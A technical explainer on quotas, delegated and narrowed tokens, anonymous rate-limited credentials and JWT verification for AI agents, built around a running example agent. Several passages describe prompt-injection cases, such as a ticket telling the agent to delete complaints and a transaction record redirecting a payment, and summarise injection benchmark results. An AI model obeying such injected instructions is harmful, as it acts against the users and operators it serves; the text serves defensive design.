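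The same error occurs on a larger scale when a company runs several copies of its gateway. Three copies with separate counters each allow 600 requests, so agent-17 can send 1,800. The company could give each copy a third of the quota, but agent-17 might then send all its requests to one copy and be refused after 200. A shared counter in a fast database that all three copies use enforces the intended quota, but adds a network call to every request.

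The copies can reduce these calls by taking credits from the shared counter in batches. If each takes 20 at a time, they make one call for every 20 requests, and the total still cannot exceed 600. But one copy may refuse the agent while the other two hold up to 40 unused credits between them. Alternatively, the company can route all requests from one agent to the same copy, which then needs no shared counter until it fails and another copy takes over.

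The company also has to decide what the gateway does when it can't reach the counter. If it refuses all requests, a fault in one database stops every agent. If it allows them all, there is no quota during the fault, and anyone able to overload the database could cause this deliberately. Refusing is safer for deletions and payments. For reading tickets, each copy of the gateway could allow a small number of requests, such as three a minute, and count them in its own memory. With three copies, a ten-minute fault would then add about 90 requests to agent-17's total. In either case, the gateway should raise an alarm, because a quota that has stopped working causes no errors that users would report.

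If the gateway keeps its request counts only in memory, a restart gives every agent a full quota again, just as a new token can. Storing the counts elsewhere prevents this, and so does starting each bucket empty after a restart.

### Dividing a quota among sub-agents

Suppose agent-17 starts three sub-agents to read tickets in parallel. If each receives a token for 600 requests an hour and the gateway counts them separately, the four agents together can send 2,400. A rule that no child may have more than its parent does not prevent this. In AgentCap, a research system for agent permissions, Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, apply such a rule to each child's call budget, but three budgets of 600 would each satisfy it. The rule has to cover the sum:

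```
reserve of the parent + quota 1 + quota 2 + quota 3 <= 600
```

Agent-17 could keep 60 requests for itself and give each sub-agent 180. A sub-agent that starts its own helpers divides its 180 the same way, so the total stays within 600 at every level. When a sub-agent finishes with 100 requests unused, the issuer can return them to the parent for the rest of the hour if it first cancels the sub-agent's token or lowers the sub-agent's limit at the gateway.

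Splitting a token bucket among sub-agents means dividing both its capacity and its refill rate. If the three sub-agents split a refill rate of 10 requests a minute but each has the full capacity of 50, they can send 3 × 50 + 600 = 750 requests in an hour, compared with 650 from a single bucket.

A fixed division wastes part of the quota when the work is uneven. Every token can instead carry the original agent's identifier, and the gateway can count all requests against one quota. A fast sub-agent may use it up before the others have started. The gateway can prevent this by also limiting each sub-agent to, for example, 300 requests, and allowing a request only if it is within both limits. A shared count is also safer when the parent can create the sub-agents' tokens without contacting the issuer. With a fixed division, no one would check the sum when the tokens are created, and the parent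 could give away the same 180 requests four times.

### Cost budgets

Counting requests is a poor way to measure usage when some requests use many more resources or return much more data than others. If the ticket server's list operation returns up to 100 tickets, 600 requests can fetch 60,000 tickets. A company that wants to limit how much customer data an agent can take should therefore deduct one credit for each ticket returned. Either the server has to report that number to the gateway, or the gateway has to count the tickets in the response.

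A spending limit raises a further difficulty, because the price of a call is often known only afterwards. For example, an agent might have a budget of 10 dollars a day for a paid AI service, where a call typically costs 20 cents but can cost up to one dollar. If the gateway adds up prices only as calls finish, an agent that has spent 9.90 dollars could start 20 calls at once. All 20 would pass the check, and the total could reach 29.90 dollars. The gateway can avoid this by reserving the maximum price before each call and returning the difference afterwards. It would then refuse all 20 calls, since only 10 cents remain. However, this means that only ten calls can run at the same time at the start of the day, although the budget would probably cover 50. The method also needs a maximum price for every call, which can be set, for example, by limiting the length of the answer.

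### Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials

All these counts require the verifier to recognize an agent or its user, which a public website often can't do. Thousands of people may use the same AI platform, and their agents' requests come from a small range of network addresses, so a site that blocks the source of an attack may also block all the platform's honest users. *Anonymous credentials* (2025), from the website-protection company Cloudflare, proposes a way for sites to limit each user's requests without learning who the user is or linking one visit to the next.

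Privacy Pass, a standard for anonymous single-use tokens, already provides a simple way to enforce a quota. An AI platform could issue each user up to 100 tokens an hour, and a site would accept each token once. The issuer signs the tokens in a disguised form, so it cannot later recognize them. Mozilla's *PACT* describes Apple's Private Access Tokens, deployed in 2022, as a limited batch of single-use tokens that is renewed. With the RSA method that Cloudflare examined, issuing each token takes about half a kilobyte of traffic, or 500 kilobytes for 1,000 requests.

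Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) replace the batch with a single credential that its holder can use a fixed number of times. Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, specify the method. With a limit of 600, it works like this:

1. The site creates a private key and publishes the matching public key.
2. The agent generates a random secret number k and sends it to the site in encrypted form. The site uses its private key to compute a response, from which the agent obtains a credential for k. The site never sees k itself.
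3. For each request, the agent takes the next unused number i, starting from 0. From k, i and a public text called the context, it computes a value called the tag. The context names the site and can also include the current hour.
4. The agent sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret numbers in it. The proof shows that the agent has a valid credential, that i lies between 0 and 599, and that the tag follows from k and i.
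5. The site checks the proof and searches its list of accepted tags. If the tag is new, the site stores it and answers the request. If the tag is already there, the site refuses.

For its 601st request, the agent has two options, and both fail. With i = 600, it cannot produce a valid proof. With an earlier number, it produces a tag that the site already has. The formula for the tag is

```
tag = 1/(k + i) * T
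```

where T is a point on an elliptic curve that both sides compute from the context. The division takes place in arithmetic with remainders. In a toy version with remainders after division by 11, k = 3 and a limit of three uses, the factors 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 become 4, 3 and 9, because 3 × 4, 4 × 3 and 5 × 9 all leave a remainder of 1. The agent's tags are 4T, 3T and 9T. If it uses i = 1 again, it gets 3T again. The real numbers have about 77 digits, and with today's computers a site cannot work back from a tag to k + i, so tags from the same agent look unrelated.

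ARC therefore has the agent do the numbering, but the site still has to store every tag for as long as it accepts the same context. A tag takes 33 bytes, so 600 uses take about 20 kilobytes, while an ordinary counter needs only a number or two. If the site runs several servers, they need a shared list; otherwise the agent can use the same tag once at each. Yun and colleagues require the check for repeated tags, but Yun (2026), in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, the companion draft for web requests, only recommends it. A site that skipped the check would accept one valid tag any number of times.

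This approach also shares other weaknesses with ordinary counters. If the site puts the current hour into the context, the same credential allows 600 new uses every hour, so the agent can make 1,200 requests just before and after the hour changes. An agent that obtains a second credential also gets a second quota, so a party that can identify the user, such as the AI platform, must limit how many credentials each user receives.

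The site that checks an ARC credential needs the private key used to issue it, as with HS256, so Yun restricts the scheme to cases where the same organization issues and checks credentials. ARC also takes more computing time than one-time tokens. In Cloudflare's measurements, a server needed 1.35 milliseconds to issue a credential for 1,000 uses and 0.74 milliseconds to check each use, for a total of about 741 milliseconds. The total for 1,000 one-time tokens of the faster of two kinds was about 156 milliseconds. Cloudflare measured an earlier version of ARC that lacked the proof that i lies within the limit, and this proof adds further work.

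Cloudflare considers the lack of revocation ARC's main drawback. A malicious user can make all 600 requests even if the first ten were clearly an attack. A related scheme, Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), stores a hidden balance in the credential. After each request, the site issues a new credential with a lower balance and records that the old one has been used. The site can subtract more for a resource-intensive or suspicious request, or refuse to issue the next credential.

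| | Ordinary counter | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier must recognize the agent | Yes | No | No |
| The verifier stores | A number or two for each agent | Every accepted tag | A mark for every used credential |
| Several requests at the same time | Yes | Yes | No, each needs the credential from the last |
| Different charges for different requests | Yes | No | Yes |
| The verifier can stop the agent early | Yes | No | Yes |

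ARC will not become a standard in its present form. According to the document history of the IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026), the working group stopped work on 22 July 2026 because it had found no attractive version that would prevent quantum computers from linking uses. Both ARC drafts expired on 3 September. Patton's *Late binding with PQ privacy* (2026) explains that a quantum computer could calculate k + i from a tag, and that tags from the same agent would give nearby numbers, such as k + 4 and k + 5. Someone who stores tags today could therefore link them years later. Patton presents a replacement formula without this weakness, but the computation it needs grows in proportion to the limit, which rules it out for high limits.

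According to Patton, ACT in its current form does not have the same privacy problem. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, March 2026) is a draft for using ACT on the web, but they published it as individuals and not for the working group. For now, a site that must limit agents it cannot identify can use the standardized one-time tokens. The company with agent-17 knows its own agent, so it needs only an ordinary shared counter.

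## Issuing narrower tokens for single calls and sub-agents

A quota limits the number of requests but not their kind. Suppose the company now has agent-17 answer routine questions and delete spam, besides reading tickets. The easiest change is to put all three scopes, "tickets:read tickets:write tickets:delete", into the morning's token. At 10:20 the agent reads a ticket with a hidden instruction to delete every complaint about a certain product. The agent follows it, and the gateway forwards the requests because the token permits deletion until 13:00. Agent-17 may need this permission for only a few seconds each morning, but it keeps it for four hours, and any text it reads in that time could trigger a deletion.

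Suresh and Gao trace the problem to broad tokens, which merge the choice of an action with the decision to allow it. The token already covers everything the agent might do in the session, so when the model chooses an action, nobody decides whether it should go ahead. The company can separate the two decisions by issuing a token for each call, subject to approval by a component outside the model. It can also divide the work among sub-agents and give each one a token for its own part.

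### A token for each call

With per-call tokens, agent-17 starts the morning without permission to delete anything. When the model proposes to delete ticket 8841, the program around it asks the issuer for a token, and the issuer returns one with these limits:

```
"scope": "tickets:delete",
"ticket_id": "8841",
"max_requests": 1,
"iat": 1791368400,
"exp": 1791368430
```

The token lasts 30 seconds and allows one request. A thief who copied it could delete only the ticket that the agent was about to delete.

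Narrow tokens alone don't stop an injected instruction. The agent can request one token after another, and if the issuer grants every request, the agent still has broad permission. Suresh and Gao tested this in a small scenario with three malicious calls. An agent with standing permission carried out all three. A version that limited only the lifetime of tokens and the number of calls let eight calls through before it reached the limit on calls. Their own system, AgentCap, checks further conditions before it issues a token. It blocked the three malicious calls and still completed the intended work.

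The issuer therefore needs to base refusals on something that injected text cannot change. For agent-17, it could refuse to issue a token for deleting any ticket that the company's spam filter has not marked. It can also base refusals on the stage of a task. In a travel example by Subramanian and Sengupta, a coordinating agent has a budget of 5,000 dollars and gives a flight-booking agent 1,500 of it, with a token that only allows holding seats. Once the user approves the whole plan, the coordinator revokes the first tokens and issues new ones that allow payment of the exact amounts. Until then, text hidden on an airline's page could cause a wrong reservation but no payment.

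Per-call tokens make the agent constantly dependent on the issuer. At 600 requests an hour, the issuer has to make 600 decisions an hour, and the agent stops working whenever the issuer is down. This has little benefit for reading tickets, since the issuer usually has no more reason to refuse the 300th ticket than the first. Agent-17 could reasonably use a 15-minute token for reading and a separate token for each reply or deletion.

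### Separate tokens for sub-agents

Agent-17 could also assign reading to one sub-agent, reader-1, and deleting to another. Reader-1 gets a token for "tickets:read", so an instruction hidden in a ticket reaches an agent that cannot delete anything.

The instruction may still cause reader-1 to send the other sub-agent a message such as "ticket 8841 is spam, delete it". In AgentCap, a message carries no permission, and each agent can act only with its own tokens. That does not help if the recipient already has a token for the harmful action. The company also has to restrict what reader-1 can pass on, for example by allowing only ticket numbers, which the issuer then checks against the spam filter's list.

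Attenuation means deriving a new token from an existing one so that it permits no more than the original. If several agents pass a permission along a chain, the last one should have only what every step allowed. *Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025), a proposal for checking permissions without a network, defines the chain's authority as the intersection of the scopes along it.

Agent-17 cannot narrow an ordinary JWT itself, because any change invalidates the issuer's signature. If it gives reader-1 a copy of its token, reader-1 gets every permission in that token. To give reader-1 fewer permissions, agent-17 has to ask the issuer for a new token or use a format that lets the holder add restrictions.

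### Asking the issuer: token exchange

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define an OAuth request for trading one token for another. To get a token for reader-1, agent-17 would send these parameters:

```
grant_type         = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token      = (agent-17's token)
subject_token_type = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token        = (a token that identifies reader-1)
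actor_token_type   = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
resource           = https://gateway.example.com/
scope              = tickets:read-subjects
```

The issuer checks both tokens, applies its policy and signs a new token, which might contain:

```
"sub": "agent-17",
"act": {"sub": "reader-1"},
"scope": "tickets:read-subjects"
```

The act claim names the actor, the party currently using the permission. If reader-1 passes the work on, the issuer can nest reader-1's name inside a new act claim to record its earlier role. Services must ignore earlier actors and base their decision only on the current actor and the token's main claims.

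The exchange does not guarantee a narrower token, because the standard leaves that decision to the issuer. The company has to write its own check that the new token adds no scopes or hosts, expires no later and has no larger quota than the original. The client can name the servers it wants to reach in the resource parameter, but the request has no standard parameter for a quota, so the issuer needs its own rule for quotas. A client that requests several scopes at several services is requesting every scope at every service, which can be far more than it needs.

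If an administrator revokes agent-17's token, reader-1's token stays valid unless the issuer tracks which token came from which. The issuer should require the client to identify itself, or anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others.

There is little agreement on how companies should track a permission across several token exchanges. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking the permission's path. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to describe delegated actors across OAuth token types. Both documents are drafts that propose remedies.

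### Adding restrictions to a macaroon

A macaroon is a bearer token that any holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presented the format. It uses HMAC, the keyed calculation behind HS256 signatures.

The service that will check the token has a secret root key K. It chooses an identifier for the token and computes a first value:

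```
s0 = HMAC(K, "tok-5f21")
```

Agent-17 receives the identifier and s0. (In practice the service would first add its own restrictions, such as the scope, in the same way that agent-17 adds restrictions below.) Agent-17 wants reader-1 to use only the European server, and only until 09:30. It adds the two restrictions one after the other, each time with the previous result as the key:

```
s1 = HMAC(s0, "host = tickets-eu.example.com")
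s2 = HMAC(s1, "time < 09:30")
```

It then gives reader-1 the identifier, the text of both restrictions and s2, but not s0 or s1. When reader-1 requests a ticket, the gateway starts from K, repeats the three calculations and compares the result with s2. If they match, it checks the request against both restrictions.

To remove the time limit, reader-1 would need s1, the final value of a token with only the host restriction. Reader-1 has only s2, and there is no practical way to recover an HMAC's key from its result. Computing s1 directly would require s0 or K, which reader-1 also lacks. To remove the host restriction instead, reader-1 would have to compute HMAC(s0, "time < 09:30"), which requires s0.

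Reader-1 can still add a third restriction by computing HMAC(s2, ...). Adding "time < 12:00" would not extend its access, because a request has to satisfy every restriction in the token. The same rule makes macaroons safer than JWTs when a verifier is out of date. JWT software normally ignores an unfamiliar claim, but a macaroon verifier has to refuse a request if it cannot evaluate one of the restrictions.

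Agent-17 keeps s0 and can still use the broader token. If injected text causes it to send reader-1 that token instead of the restricted one, reader-1 is not bound by the restrictions. The program around the model should therefore calculate the restricted token and send it to reader-1 without showing either token to the model.

A macaroon can also require proof from another service. The company could add a restriction that requires a recent confirmation from its abuse-detection service. Reader-1 would then have to fetch the confirmation and present it with the request. Birgisson and colleagues consider these third-party restrictions the main innovation of their design.

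Checking a macaroon requires the root key, so every service that verifies macaroons can also create them, as with HS256. Anyone who steals the root key can create them too.

### Chained public-key signatures: Biscuit

Biscuit is a token format that lets the holder add restrictions but uses public-key signatures instead of a shared secret. A Biscuit token consists of blocks. The issuer writes the first block, adds a newly generated public key and signs both with its own private key. The holder receives the token and the private key that matches the new public key. To restrict the token, the holder writes another block, adds a public key it has generated and signs both with the private key it received. It then passes on all the blocks but only the newest private key.

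If reader-1 removed the last block, it would need the previous private key to use the remaining token, and agent-17 did not pass that key on. A verifier needs only the issuer's public key. It checks the first signature with that key, finds the next public key in the first block, and repeats the process through the last block. Each ticket server could therefore check Biscuit tokens itself without being able to create new ones from scratch.

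The restrictions are short logical rules. In the notation of Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, a system built on Biscuit, reader-1's time limit would be:

```
check if time($t), $t <= 2026-10-07T09:30:00Z;
```

Such rules can express more than a list of scopes, but they are small programs that the verifier must run, and the sender may be hostile. Prakash warns that complicated rules could overload the verifier's processor, and recommends that most users stick to four fixed templates, which cover tools, budget, depth and time.

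| | Token exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow the token | The issuer | Any holder | Any holder |
| Contact with the issuer to narrow it | Every time | None | None |
| Who can verify it | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Only a service with the root key | Anyone with the issuer's public key |
| Whether a verifier can create new tokens | No | Yes | No |
| Whether the issuer can refuse a sub-agent | Yes | No | No |

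The table assumes that the issuer signs exchanged tokens with a key pair, as in the running example. Agent-17 starts a few sub-agents each morning, so it can easily make three exchanges with the issuer, and the company can still refuse each one. Macaroons and Biscuit are more useful when agents constantly create sub-agents or cannot always reach the issuer.

### How AgentCap decides on each call

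AgentCap combines per-call tokens with a rule for sub-agents. It has a wrapper, through which the agent calls its tools, a policy engine that issues tokens, and a gateway that checks them. Whenever the model proposes a tool call, the wrapper asks the policy engine for a token. The token is a signed JWT with 13 claims:

| Claims | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Token identifier, agent, session | Tie the token to one agent in one session |
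| Action, resource | State what the agent may do, and to what |
| Declared intent | Names the purpose the agent gave for the call |
| Issue time, expiry, call budget | Limit how long and how often the token works |
| Prerequisites, exclusion groups | List permissions the agent must already have and groups it must not combine |
| Trust score | Records how the agent had behaved up to then |
| Audit reference | Points to the log entry for the decision |

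The policy engine issues the token only if seven conditions hold:

1. The system has not isolated the agent after earlier suspicious calls.
2. The requested permission is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Protected arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, come from an acceptable source.
4. The policy allows the declared intent for this permission.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds valid tokens for all prerequisites in the same session.
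7. The new token would not create a forbidden combination, such as access to sensitive data together with a channel to the outside.

The third condition can block attacks that no token limit can. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and a transaction record contains an instruction to send the money to an attacker. The payment action and the declared intent, "pay_bill", are both allowed, but the policy engine refuses the payment because the recipient's account appears only in text that the policy marks as untrusted. If the user's own instruction had named that account, the payment would have gone through.

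For this check, the company could trust ticket numbers in the server's own identifier field and distrust those in customers' messages. That would block a message telling agent-17 to "delete ticket 8841", but "delete all complaints" might still work, because the agent would look up the complaints and take their numbers from the trusted field.

The declared intent is even weaker evidence, because the model supplies it and an attacker may influence what the model declares. It only prevents the agent from getting a token for one approved purpose and using it for another.

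The trust score starts at 0.8 by default, falls by 30 percent with every refused or abnormal call, and recovers slowly. Three such calls lower it to 0.274, and the system revokes all the agent's tokens. The published banking policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments. With the default settings, a single mistaken refusal would lower the score to 0.56 and block further payments until the agent had made 79 normal calls.

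Before a call reaches the tool, the gateway checks the token's signature, expiry, revocation status and remaining budget. It also checks that the agent presenting the token is the one named in it, and that the call matches the permitted action and resource.

### Parent and child tokens in AgentCap

An agent can pass part of its permission to another agent in the same session by signing a child token. A child token is valid only if it meets five conditions, where "depth" is the number of further times that agents may pass the permission on:

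```
child action   =  parent action
child resource =  parent resource
child budget   <= parent budget
child expiry   <= parent expiry
child depth    <  parent depth
```

AgentCap counts calls over a token's whole life, so agent-17's hourly quota becomes a budget of 600 calls in a token that expires at 10:00. Here are two possible children:

| | Agent-17's token | Child for reader-1 | Child for reader-2 |
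|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Read | Read | Read |
| Resource | Tickets on both servers | Tickets on both servers | Tickets on both servers |
| Budget | 600 calls | 180 calls | 180 calls |
| Expiry | 10:00 | 09:30 | 10:30 |
| Depth | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Result | | Valid | Invalid |

Reader-2's token is invalid for two reasons: it would expire half an hour after its parent, and its depth is not lower than its parent's. Changing the expiry to 09:30 would fix only the first. Depth must fall at every step because agents could otherwise pass the permission on without end. Reader-1 can therefore pass on its permission once more, with a depth of 0, and the agent that receives it cannot pass it on.

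The gateway checks reader-1's call by following the chain from reader-1's token back to the policy engine's. At each step it checks the signature, the conditions above and whether anyone has revoked the token. In two of Suresh and Gao's scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to enlarge a delegated permission or to use it in an unrelated session.

The rule requires a child token's resource to equal its parent's, so agent-17 cannot limit reader-1 to the European server. To do that, it would have to obtain a separate token for each server from the policy engine and delegate the one for the European server. The rule also does not limit the sum of the children's budgets.

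### What the AgentCap tests show

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of simulated tasks in which the output of tools contains injected instructions. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, the messaging service Slack and office work, with 97 tasks without an attack and 949 attacked cases. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases, to which Suresh and Gao added 51 clean ones. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's action. They ran two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, with and without AgentCap:

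| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without and with | Tasks completed under attack, without and with | Change in tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% | -3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0.00% | 75.68%, 75.04% | -7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 62.24% | -11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0.00% | 72.96%, 65.37% | -5.9 points |

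Each condition ran only once, so differences of about a point in task completion are not meaningful, but the drop in successful attacks is too large to be chance. On InjecAgent, AgentCap also clearly reduced task completion under attack, by about 8 to 12 points, because it blocked legitimate calls.

Three kinds of attack still worked with GPT-4o. The first aimed only to produce a false text answer, which involves no tool call and so never reaches the gateway. The second used an argument that the policy did not protect, and the third placed the attacker's value in a field that the policy had not marked as untrusted. The last two exploit mistakes in the policy, and a company writing its own policy is likely to make more of these mistakes.

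Suresh and Gao consulted the user task descriptions when writing their AgentDojo policies, and for InjecAgent they used its list of the legitimate tool for each task. They fixed the policies before the test runs and included no rules against particular attack texts. Still, few companies know in advance every task that users will give an agent. The attacks also came from existing benchmarks and weren't designed to get around AgentCap. The zeros for GPT-5.4 therefore don't show how it would fare against an attacker who knew which fields the policy trusts.

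The results also don't show how much of the protection comes from tokens. The policy engine checks the source of arguments before it issues a token, and a system could make the same check without tokens. Suresh and Gao report no benchmark run with that check switched off.

Suresh and Gao also compared AgentCap with Progent, which also checks tool calls against a policy but has the model write the policy at runtime. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04 percent of the clean tasks and 59.64 percent of the attacked ones, compared with 78.35 and 74.88 percent for AgentCap. More attacks also succeeded against Progent. They attribute its lower completion rates to the generated policies, which often allowed only the argument values the model had anticipated. The results therefore reflect the difference between hand-written and generated policies as much as the difference between the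 two enforcement methods, and a company that cannot write a policy for every task would not get AgentCap's results.

All these results assume that attackers cannot obtain the keys, corrupt the gateway or reach a tool by another route. The last assumption often fails outside tests. Prakash cites a scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which required authentication. If a ticket server accepts calls without a token, an agent with a narrow token can avoid its limits by omitting the token.

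### Two systems for longer chains: AIP and CAPMAS

AgentCap sends every call through its own gateway. Prakash proposes the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) for agents and services of different organizations that share no gateway. AIP uses a signed JWT when an agent calls a service directly and a Biscuit token when agents delegate to one another. To delegate, an agent adds a signed block that names the recipient, gives a reason and may remove tools, reduce the budget or shorten the lifetime. A child can therefore lose individual tools, which AgentCap's rule does not allow. The receiving service checks the whole chain of blocks itself.

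In AIP, a budget of 50 cents in a token is a ceiling for that token, but the verifier does not add up what the agent has already spent. The verifier checks only that the required reason is not empty, so the reason is useful mainly for later investigation.

Prakash measured small delays. A token with five delegations took less than a millisecond to check and was about 2.2 to 2.4 kilobytes long. In ten runs in which one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to an average total of 2.75 seconds. Prakash also tested six kinds of invalid token or delegation, including forged, expired and over-broad tokens, 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600. An ordinary signed JWT caught four of the six kinds but missed delegations that went too deep or left the reason empty. These tests confirm that the software enforces its own rules, but they did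 not include prompt injection, so they cannot be compared with AgentCap's.

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses macaroons and adds a method for choosing the first token's permissions. The issuer compares the user's question with descriptions of all available operations and grants at most the ten closest matches. Each agent that passes the token on adds its name and a list of the operations it still permits. An operation is allowed only if it appears on every list and every named agent may perform it.

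In a test with 1,217 operations, the issuer granted everything a task needed in 90.9 percent of cases. The other tasks would fail for lack of a permission. About three quarters of the granted operations were unnecessary. Lowering the maximum number of granted operations from ten to three reduced that share to 40 percent, but only 67.7 percent of tasks got all they needed. Granting ten operations still exposes far less than granting all 1,217. Veski and colleagues ran no attack benchmark, and they assume that the agents' software honestly adds its name and restrictions, even if the model misbehaves.

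They report that adding a restriction is 30 times faster than token exchange, but that figure applies to the first restriction, which takes 0.01 milliseconds against 0.30. The advantage falls to ten times with ten restrictions and two and a half times with 100. These differences would not be noticeable at present, because a request in their complete prototype took 10.8 seconds on average, of which the model's own calls took about 10.

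In a simulation of up to 25 delegations in a row, CAPMAS also took about half as long as token exchange, because agents did not have to contact the issuer at each step. But in CAPMAS only the issuer has the root key, so services must ask the issuer to check every call. With token exchange, agents contact the issuer once per delegation, and services can then check the signed tokens themselves. If agent-17 gives three readers 180 tickets each, token exchange requires three requests to the issuer and CAPMAS requires 540.

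## Verifying a token, and the errors that remove its limits

When services check signed tokens themselves, as they can with token exchange, each service must perform every check. A gateway can have the right public key and still fail to enforce a limit, for example because a programmer left one setting out of a library call. Ordinary requests still succeed, so nobody notices the error until someone presents a token that the gateway should have refused.

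### The checks in order

Anthropic publishes a full procedure for checking Claude Code session tokens, which coding sessions present to a customer's internal services. The table shows this procedure beside the values the gateway would require from agent-17. If any check fails, the verifier must reject the request.

| Check | Claude Code session token | Agent-17's token | Lost if the verifier skips it |
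|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Type | Starts with sk-ant-cc- | typ is at+jwt | Protection against other kinds of token |
| 2. Key | kid is in Anthropic's key set | kid is in the issuer's key set | All limits, because anyone can sign with their own key |
| 3. Algorithm | ES256 | ES256 | All limits, if the library also accepts an unsafe method |
| 4. Signature | Valid | Valid | All limits, because the holder can rewrite any claim |
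| 5. Issuer | iss is ccr | iss is issuer.example.com | The rule about who may grant access |
| 6. Audience | aud contains the customer's environment ID | aud is gateway.example.com | The restriction to one customer or service |
| 7. Role | ccr:role is session_worker | client_id is a registered agent | The restriction to one purpose or agent |
| 8. Time | exp is in the future | The current time lies between nbf and exp | The time window |
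| 9. Request | The service's own policy allows it | scope, allowed_hosts and the request count allow it | The limits on operations, hosts and number of requests |

Checks 1 to 3 use data that the verifier reads before it has confirmed that the token is genuine. The prefix sk-ant-cc- is not part of the JWT, so the signature does not cover it, and the verifier removes it first. The prefix distinguishes these tokens from those of sessions on Anthropic's own servers, which start with sk-ant-si- and use a different key set. Anyone can put the prefix in front of another token, so the verifier must still run all the later checks.

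The key identifier, kid, also comes from whoever sends the token, so the verifier may use it only to select a key from the set it has already obtained from the issuer. A JWT header can also contain a web address for fetching keys. A verifier that fetched keys from any address it was given would check an attacker's signature with the attacker's own key. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026), the IETF's draft revision of its security advice for JWTs, adds that such an address could make the verifier request data from the company's internal network, and recommends comparing the address with a list of permitted locations. Agent-17's gateway doesn't need this feature and can refuse tokens that use it.

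If a token's key identifier (`kid`) is missing from the verifier's copy of the key set, Anthropic advises fetching the set once more before rejecting the token, because the issuer may have started to use a new key. The gateway should limit how often it refetches the set. Otherwise, someone could send thousands of tokens with invented identifiers and trigger a fetch each time.

A gateway that trusts several issuers must keep each issuer's keys separate. Suppose it accepts tokens from the company and a partner but stores all their public keys in one pool. The partner could then sign a token that names the company as its issuer, and both the signature check and the issuer check would pass. Sheffer and colleagues therefore require the application to confirm that the key belongs to the issuer named in the token. Microsoft made a related error in 2023, when its business email service accepted tokens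 signed with a key for consumer accounts.

After the signature check, the order matters less, because a request has to pass all the remaining checks anyway. The gateway's whole procedure for agent-17 could look like this, with a clock tolerance of 60 seconds:

```
header = decode the first part of the token
refuse unless header.typ == "at+jwt"
refuse unless header.alg == "ES256"
key = keys["issuer.example.com"][header.kid], or refuse
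refuse unless signature_is_valid("ES256", key, token)

claims = decode the second part of the token
refuse unless claims.iss == "issuer.example.com"
refuse unless claims.aud == "gateway.example.com"
refuse unless claims.client_id is a registered agent
refuse unless claims.nbf - 60 <= now < claims.exp + 60
refuse unless claims.scope covers the operation
refuse unless claims.allowed_hosts contains the host
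refuse unless add_one(claims.sub) <= claims.max_requests_per_hour
```

A well-maintained library can do most of this up to the time check, if the company configures it to. The company has to write the last three lines itself.

The customer's service has to decide which requests to allow with a Claude Code session token. The token's act claim contains the user who started the session, in the form "user:" followed by an identifier. Sessions that an organization starts with a service key have no user. Anthropic advises against treating a session as if the user had logged in directly, because any code in the session can present the token. If a service exchanges the token for an internal credential, that credential should cover only what a coding session needs and expire no later than the token.

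### Reading claims without verifying them

Most libraries have a function that decodes a JWT without checking it, which is useful for debugging. If a programmer uses it in the gateway, agent-17 can change its quota to 60,000 and the gateway will apply the new number.

Even software built to manage identities can fail to check signatures. Keycloak, a widely used open-source issuer, sends signed tokens to invite people to an organization. DEV Community's *Keycloak Unlocked* (2026) reports that it did not check the signature on these invitations, so anyone with a valid one could change the organization and email address in it and join a different organization. The flaw has a severity score of 8.1 out of 10. Vulners' *CVE-2026-31946 OpenOLAT* records that OpenOLAT, an e-learning platform, did not verify JWT signatures in one of its sign-in methods from version 10.5.4 until version 20.2.5. (A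 CVE number identifies a publicly reported security flaw.) A reviewer therefore has to check every place where a program reads a token, including less obvious ones such as sign-up links.

Programs that use Anthropic's tools can easily end up with unverified or partly verified claims. Scripts that run before Claude starts can use a built-in command, decode-token, which checks the signature and expiry and prints the claims. It does not check the issuer, audience or role, so a script that grants access must check those itself. The session also has an environment variable containing the user's email address, which Anthropic's software copies from the token without verifying the signature. Anthropic considers this variable suitable for labelling code changes but not for deciding access.

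The simplest fix is to prevent the rest of the program from reading an unverified token. One function makes all the checks and returns the claims, and the other parts of the gateway receive only its result. The company can then search its code for any other call that decodes a token.

### Letting the token choose the algorithm

A verifier that runs whichever algorithm is named in the alg field of a token's header lets the sender decide how it checks the token. Four of the library flaws reported in 2026 come from this mistake.

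The JWT format allows the value "none" in the "alg" header, which means that the token has no signature. This value is meant for tokens that are protected in some other way. A verifier that accepts unsigned tokens from outside has no protection against forgery, because anyone can write one with any claims.

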